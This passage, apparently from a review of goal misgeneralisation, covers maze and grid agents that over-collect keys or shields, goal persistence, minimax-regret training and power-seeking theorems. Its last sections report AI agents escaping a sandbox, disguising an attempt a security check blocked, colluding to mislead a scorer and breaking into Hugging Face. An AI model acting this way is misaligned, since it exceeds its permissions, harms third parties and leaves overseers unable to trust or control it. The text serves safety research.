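Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys because the training mazes had so many chests. An agent with a key soon finds a chest, so the main difficulty is finding keys. Keys also turn up more often than rewards, which may make them easier to learn about.

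The evidence is mostly descriptive. The paper shows that the average reward was much lower in the test mazes, but it does not count the surplus keys. A lower reward alone could also mean that the agent got lost or that the mazes offered less reward.

Even if training had included a few surplus keys, the agent might still have learned to collect them. With a discount factor of 0.999, taking a ten-move detour for each of five surplus keys would reduce the value of a chest opened afterwards by only about 5%. The agent would have gained little by skipping them, unless the episode was about to run out of time.

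### Shields with no monsters left

Shah and colleagues built a cleaner test, in which all the agents faced the same situation and differed only in their training. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five monsters and five shields. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it collides with a monster. If it has a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

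The researchers trained ten agents on 25-step episodes, ten on 100-step episodes and ten on 200-step episodes. All trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time their performance had levelled off. The researchers then dropped the best and worst agents from each group and tested each of the others on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience without them. In the longer test, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. The 25-step group then kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than the 200-step group. The 100-step group behaved almost exactly like the 200-step group. Once the monsters were gone, agents in these two groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

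The 25-step agents had earned points in training for eating apples, but never for collecting shields. This differs from the errors in the last section, where the reward function gave points for a means to the goal. The 25-step agents still ate more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so they had partly learned when shields were useful.

The agents made shields useless by removing the monsters themselves, without any outside change to the grid during the test. Any agent that completes one stage of a task can create the same kind of situation if its training episodes usually end before that stage is complete.

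Neither experiment shows how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, since it came from another project and nobody had designed it to fail.

### What an earlier goal leaves behind

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether such preferences survive further training. They trained agents to find one kind of object in small mazes, then retrained them to find another. The objects, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents first trained on one object each. Eight copies of each agent then trained on the eight red or black objects, one object per copy. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

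To measure preferences, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted the agent's choice.

Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between most of these objects.

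Preferences learned in the first stage often persisted through the second. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent that had trained only on red crosses. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents. If the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses came to value red even more but valued the cross shape much less than an agent that had started with red crosses.

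#### A model of how preferences build up

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. Instead of simulating the agent's 4.8 million network parameters, it simulates how training changes ten numbers. In a simplified version, each number is the value of one colour or shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The logistic function turns this value into the chance that the agent reaches the object, p = σ(v). Training raises v to maximise

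p + τh(p)

where h(p) is the entropy, which is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. The second term keeps v from growing forever, and the maximum is at v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.7, so the target is about 1.4, which corresponds to reaching the object 80% of the time.

Each stage of training starts from the previous stage's final values and splits the remaining shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape. If all values start at zero, the results are as follows.

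| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, because it is red. It needs only another 0.7, so red rises to 1.05 and the cross shape gets just 0.35.

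The full model also allows some features to change faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Its average prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.20, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. Persistence therefore depends mostly on which goals an agent has trained on, and less on their order.

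When Brown and Young fitted the model only to single-stage agents, it also predicted the behaviour of two-stage agents. However, they trained just one agent for each training sequence, and all the agents used the same algorithm and type of network.

#### From old goals to old subgoals

In these mazes, every object the agents trained on was an end in itself, because reaching it earned the reward. A key or a shield never earned a reward, so the claim that a subgoal would persist through later training in the same way is an inference.

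There is some reason to expect agents to keep pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful. A preference for keys is stored in the same network as a preference for chests, and further training may leave it unchanged if no keys appear. But a former subgoal often stays in view during later training, where detours to it take time. In the model, training lowers the value of an unrewarded object that competes with the goal, so the preference would probably weaken. To test this directly, researchers could train agents on keys and chests, retrain them on a task without keys, and then check whether they still collect keys when keys reappear. They could retrain a second group with useless keys in the maze.

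### Training on the cases that tell goals apart

If useless keys are rare in training, an agent can ignore the difference and lose little reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this. It calls a training environment, or level, *distinguishing* if a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can do badly there on the right one.

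Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can still get the best possible score on all the other levels, so its average is at most α below the best possible, even if it scores 0 on every distinguishing level. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average, it can accept this one when α ≤ ε.

With α at 1%, for example, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training. If it loses 0.5 on each distinguishing level and is then used only on such levels, its average loss is 0.5. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Which policy the network learns also depends on which is easier to learn.

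#### Minimax regret

*Regret* is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. *Minimax-regret training* aims to minimize the agent's regret on the levels where it is highest. An adversary, usually a program that selects or modifies levels, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent wastes time on surplus keys, mazes with surplus keys have high regret, so they make up more of the training.

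Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best average score on any mixture of the available levels. They assume the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so on average over any mixture.

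The guarantee applies only to levels the adversary can produce, and it requires a correct reward on all of them. It also assumes that training gets close to the minimax optimum, which current methods do not always achieve.

#### How far it worked

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds, including a version of keys and chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. The threshold was similar in a maze where a piece of cheese was usually in one corner. When the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough.

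They compared this with two regret-based methods. One stores and replays levels with high estimated regret, and the other also makes small random changes to those levels. Both need the best possible score on each level. When a separate algorithm calculated that score exactly, the level-editing method avoided the failure in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

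The best possible score is seldom known, so the more realistic version used the highest score that the agent had ever achieved on the level. In keys and chests, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the estimate was too low. As a result, the adversary's regret estimates were also too low on the levels that would have corrected the agent.

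With no distinguishing levels to start from, the regret-based methods could succeed only if the edits created some. Otherwise a different approach is needed, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do.

### Goals and habits

An agent that collects useless keys may be pursuing keys as a goal, or it may have a *habit* of moving towards any key it sees, whatever the result. The difference matters if circumstances change again. If someone locks the keys in a cupboard, nothing triggers the habit, but an agent that pursues keys may look for a way to open the cupboard.

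Langosco and colleagues tried to measure goal-directedness by comparing how probable a path would be under two models. One was an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The other was a *device*, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was over 99.9% likely to have come from an agent. The probability was about 7% for a policy that wandered at random until it found a memorised route.

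This measure separates competence from incompetence, but it is a weak test for habits. The researchers generated the paths themselves on a simple grid, and each device could detect only what was in the cell directly in front of it. A rule such as "take the shortest path to the nearest key" would produce the same path as an agent that pursues keys.

The consistent choices in Brown and Young's experiments do not settle the matter either, because habits of different strengths would also produce a ranking. Brown and Young's model resembles the Rescorla-Wagner theory of how animals learn to associate a signal with food, and it predicts choices from the values of colours and shapes without any planning.

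Several details suggest habit rather than desire. The agent that tried to reach the keys in its inventory already had them, so a desire to possess keys would not explain its behaviour, although the agent might have mistaken them for new ones. In another example from Shah and colleagues, the language model Gopher had to evaluate an expression after asking for the values of any unknown variables. All ten examples in its prompt had two unknowns. When given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?", which looks more like repeating a pattern than seeking information.

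In CoinRun, the agent's value network gave its highest scores to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin normally was. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy does not use the value network to choose actions, so it can keep moving right even after reaching the positions with the highest estimated value.

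However, agents find their way around walls to keys in mazes they have never seen, so their behaviour cannot be a fixed sequence of moves. The Sokoban networks described earlier also show that a trained network can compute a route internally. But an agent could use such a route either to pursue a goal or to carry out a habit.

It would take two changes to the keys-and-chests game to tell the explanations apart. One removes the purpose of the keys, and the other removes the result of picking them up. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the agent can recognise the change.

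| Change | Keys are only a means | Keys are an end | Keys trigger a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closed chests remain | Agent ignores the keys | Agent collects them | Agent walks to them |
| Chests remain, but touching a key no longer adds it to the inventory | Agent ignores the keys | Agent ignores them | Agent walks to them |

The second row can distinguish an end from a habit, but the existing tests resemble the first row, which cannot. Psychologists use a related test with animals. If a rat keeps pressing a lever after the food it delivers has lost its value, they treat the pressing as a habit.

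An agent that does not learn during the test needs another way to know that a key is useless. The researchers could teach it beforehand, using other objects, that nothing on a grey floor can be picked up. They would then place some keys on grey floor and others on ordinary floor. They could also teach a second group of agents the same lesson with keys included, to check that the network can learn it.

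If an agent walked to the dead keys, it might be acting out of habit, or it might have failed to apply the lesson to keys. The result would be easier to interpret if the agent ignored the dead keys but still collected working ones after the last chest was open, because a simple response to the sight of a key could not explain that behaviour.

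## Intermediate goals in general-purpose AI agents

A maze agent that collects more keys than it needs wastes a little time. The same error would matter more in an agent that works on a company's computers, where it could collect passwords, money and processing power instead of keys. One of the main worries in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is that capable agents will seek such resources far beyond what their tasks require.

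### The argument

The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), who called its starting point *instrumental convergence*. With a later addition about training, it has four steps:

1. Many final goals call for the same means. An agent that designs drugs and one that trades shares both do better with more computing power, wider access and no interruptions.
2. Training on many tasks therefore rewards those means repeatedly, whatever the individual tasks are.
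3. An agent trained this way may come to seek them in general, including where nobody wants it to.
4. If the agent is capable enough, it may get them at people's expense.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It by proponents of the argument, compares such means to fuel. Almost all drivers have to stop for petrol sometimes, wherever they are going.

The analogy supports the claim that certain means are useful, which is weaker than the claim that agents will pursue them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* distinguishes the two claims, following an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Most people would find a million dollars useful, but few rob banks to get it, because the risks are high and they care about other things too.

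An agent could work out during each task that access would help, and seek it only for that task. Alternatively, training could give it a tendency to seek access that persists after the task ends, like the maze agent's tendency to collect keys.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the first step a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

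POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. A robot that can choose between two places to stay takes the better one, which raises its power to 2/3. With ten places to choose from, its power is 10/11.

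These figures depend on how the rewards are distributed, so Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with death, a cherry or an apple, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. If a robot could settle in any of 100 cells or be switched off, and all 101 rewards were different, being off would be best in one of every 101 reassignments.

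Turner and colleagues prove a general result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. If an agent cannot leave the shutdown state once it enters, and could instead settle in at least two other states, then avoiding shutdown is optimal under most ways of reassigning rewards among states.

The theorem has several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues point out:

- It covers only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent can observe everything relevant.
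- "Most" gives every reassignment equal weight, but designers choose rewards deliberately. They can reward a robot for switching itself off when it has finished.
- The shutdown result concerns agents that look very far ahead. The results for more short-sighted agents require symmetries that few environments have.
- It describes where an agent ends up and not how it gets there. In one of their examples, gaining power is a detour under most reward functions.
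- It does not show that the agent would take power away from anyone else.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that agents be optimal. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* if rearranging its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to death has n rearranged versions that lead to survival, and no two of these versions coincide, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

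The condition is weak enough that even an agent choosing its ending at random meets it. That agent survives two thirds of the time because two of the three endings involve survival. An agent that always chooses death does not meet the condition. The theorem therefore shows how outcomes are distributed over possible settings, but not whether a particular trained agent is pursuing anything.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the convergence claim has some truth but may predict little, because options often can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. A repair robot has more power in a room full of tools than in a room with many exits, while a delivery robot may have more in the room with exits. The paper finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad,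 2024) identifies five challenges for the leading theorems and questions how much we can learn from those theorems about existential risk.

### Objections and answers

#### Trained agents need not seek reward

The first theorem assumes an agent that maximises its reward, but a trained network may not do this. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward changes the network during training but does not ensure that the network will seek reward in new situations. The CoinRun agent, for example, earned reward only for reaching the coin, but it ran to the end of the level. An agent that learned similarly narrow behaviour might not seek resources at all, even if they would help it earn reward.

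An agent can acquire an unwanted tendency without aiming at reward. In the maze game, keys earned no reward, but the agent learned to collect them because they led to chests. If wider permissions help with thousands of training tasks, training can strengthen the habit of seeking permissions in the same way. This supports only the cautious claim that an agent *may* come to seek such means. Training tasks in which extra permissions are useless or forbidden would work against the habit, just as mazes with surplus keys worked against the habit of collecting keys.

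#### Random goals do not converge on much

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow questions whether many goals call for the same means. He imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, and applies standard decision theory to her choices. Sia is biased towards preserving her present desires and towards choices that leave less to chance or give her more options later. But he finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources and improving oneself.

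A small calculation illustrates the first bias. Suppose Sia can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D, and she values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip is worth the average of two of these numbers, which is seldom very high, so it is her best choice only 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain outcome.

This bias can conflict with the bias towards keeping options open. Having more options later means that more possible plans begin with the same step, but it also makes the result less predictable. Gallow writes that he has no idea which effect will be stronger in a particular decision.

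The weakest point in Gallow's argument is the random choice of Sia's desires, which Gallow himself names as the place to object. If every outcome gets an independent random value, Sia may love a world with 100 trees and hate one with 101. Real goals usually give similar outcomes similar values. Developers also don't assign tasks at random, and more computing power, time and access would help with most programming or research tasks. Gallow's result therefore weakens the claim about all possible goals more than it weakens a narrower claim about the long, difficult tasks that people give to AI agents.

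#### A means loses its appeal when it stops helping

An agent that wants access only as a means should give it up when it is no longer useful or when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Some trained agents behave this way. Among the agents that collected shields against monsters, those with enough experience of a monster-free grid stopped favoring shields once the monsters were gone. On this view, competent agents are less likely to keep pursuing access that no longer helps them, because they are better at judging what is still useful.

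This reply assumes that the agent has learned when to stop, which the shield-collecting agents with short training episodes had not. Open-ended tasks may also have no natural stopping point. Suppose an agent has an 8% chance of failing, and each additional piece of information would halve that chance. If gathering information has no downside, the agent always has a reason to continue. If gathering each piece is as bad as a 1.5-point increase in the chance of failure, the agent should stop after two, because the third would reduce the risk by only one point. Whether the agent stops therefore depends on whether it takes the downsides for other people into account.

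A subgoal can also do harm while it is still useful. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish its task causes damage even if it drops that subgoal a minute later.

### Goals and subgoals in text

Most general-purpose agents today are language models that a program runs in a loop. The model writes text, the program carries out any commands in it, and the results become part of the model's next input. The goal is a written instruction. The model may write its subgoals in a plan, in messages to other agents, or in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it produces before it acts.

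This makes their subgoals easier to read than the vectors of a contrastive agent. But a written subgoal is only evidence about what drives the agent's behaviour, since a network can represent a plan that its final output doesn't follow, as in the chess experiments. The input can also contain conflicting instructions, and the agent has to decide which one sets the goal.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a conflict in an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model's task was to speed up the training of a small language model as part of a public challenge called the NanoGPT speedrun. Staff told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the challenge's instructions asked participants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions. Earlier models had given up when restricted by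 the *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them, but this one spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions and then posted its results.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised it. The model openly stated, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was avoiding the check. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judged actions one at a time could miss what they were leading to.

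OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. This suggests that unwanted actions can arise without a new goal, since an agent that retains its objective but loses a restriction will pursue subgoals the restriction should have ruled out. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

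### The July 2026 evaluation

A larger incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and return a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes what happened next. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

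About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the code for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code and reject answers from unintended methods. They therefore worked together to mislead the scorer, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, stressed in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

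The agents' subgoals formed a chain. To pass, an agent needed the code. To use the code, it needed to make its method look legitimate, which required knowing how the scorer worked. The agents hoped to learn this at Hugging Face. One agent, which had taken over an earlier agent's work, acted somewhat like a high-level policy. It did much of the planning and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

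METR looked at the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
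| Restarting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by learning about or gaining access to the scorer, and about 30% mainly by finding solutions or other agents' records. METR had an AI system classify the motives and did not have time to check the results carefully. The two motives were also hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

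The investigation had other limits. METR relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, and that model had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The investigators could not run tests on the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

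### What the agents were pursuing

The agents may have been trying to do their assigned task and taken extreme steps because it was impossible. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter partly blames the benchmark, citing an estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited as intended. Some agents also weighed costs and benefits, as we would expect if they were pursuing the task. One had prepared an experiment on the scorer but cancelled it after deciding that it was unlikely to help and might spoil the agent's own attempt.

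In the transcripts METR examined, the agents frequently acknowledged that they were cheating or that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to deceive a real person by email, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. None tried to alert a human. This behaviour fits better with an agent seeking a passing score than with one trying to do what the user asked.

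A learned preference for high scores would explain why the agents kept studying the scorer when they already had the code. It does not easily explain why some of them risked their own attempts to gather information for others. Many of those agents had little working time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had less to lose. But some said they wanted to help the group even when they expected nothing in return.

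The strongest sign of a more general goal is that 66 of the 100 agents mentioned infrastructure or credentials without a specific use for them. The convergence argument predicts that agents will seek resources like these. But an agent that does not know what will help it pass has reason to collect anything that might, so these mentions do not show that the agents valued access for its own sake.

Changing the evaluation could help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows what each predicts for a capable agent that understands the change.

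| Change | Trying to do the task | Trying to score highly | Lasting interest in scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is solvable, but there is an easier way to cheat | Solves it as intended | Cheats if it expects to succeed | Studies the scorer either way |
| The task is impossible and nobody will score it | Reports that it is impossible | Has no reason to study a scorer | Studies any scorer it can find |

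The investigation included no such experiments. Its agreed scope covered what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not how training had produced those reasons. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to study this question in serious cases, and that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

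On current evidence, the most likely explanation is that most of the agents were trying to get a passing score and sought information and access to help them get it. The incident therefore supports the claim that capable agents will sometimes pursue widely useful means against people's wishes. It does not show that they would keep seeking those means in a later task where they weren't useful.

### What carries over from mazes and robots

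Most of the agents in mazes and simulated robots started with untrained networks and learned one kind of task from its reward or from recordings. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then trains on many kinds of tasks, often with automated scorers. It may take a subgoal from something it has read, work one out during the task, or adopt one from another agent's message, none of which has a close equivalent in a maze.

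The numbers therefore don't apply to language models. For example, the share of mazes with surplus keys that an agent needed in training doesn't predict how many comparable tasks a language model would need. There is also no evidence here that language-model agents choose subgoals by how similar their vectors are to the goal's, as contrastive agents do.

Ambiguous training data are a problem beyond the key mazes. A language model earns the same reward for doing the task as for satisfying the scorer whenever the scorer is right. It can learn the difference only from cases where the two require different behaviour, and if the scorer rewards the wrong behaviour in those cases, training makes the problem worse.

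The problem of representations that leave out what the agent needs seems less relevant to the July incident, because the agents in the evaluation could describe the limits of their task and often did so before crossing them. Clearer instructions might still help with conflicts like the one over where to post results, but they would not be enough for an agent that understands a restriction and disregards it.
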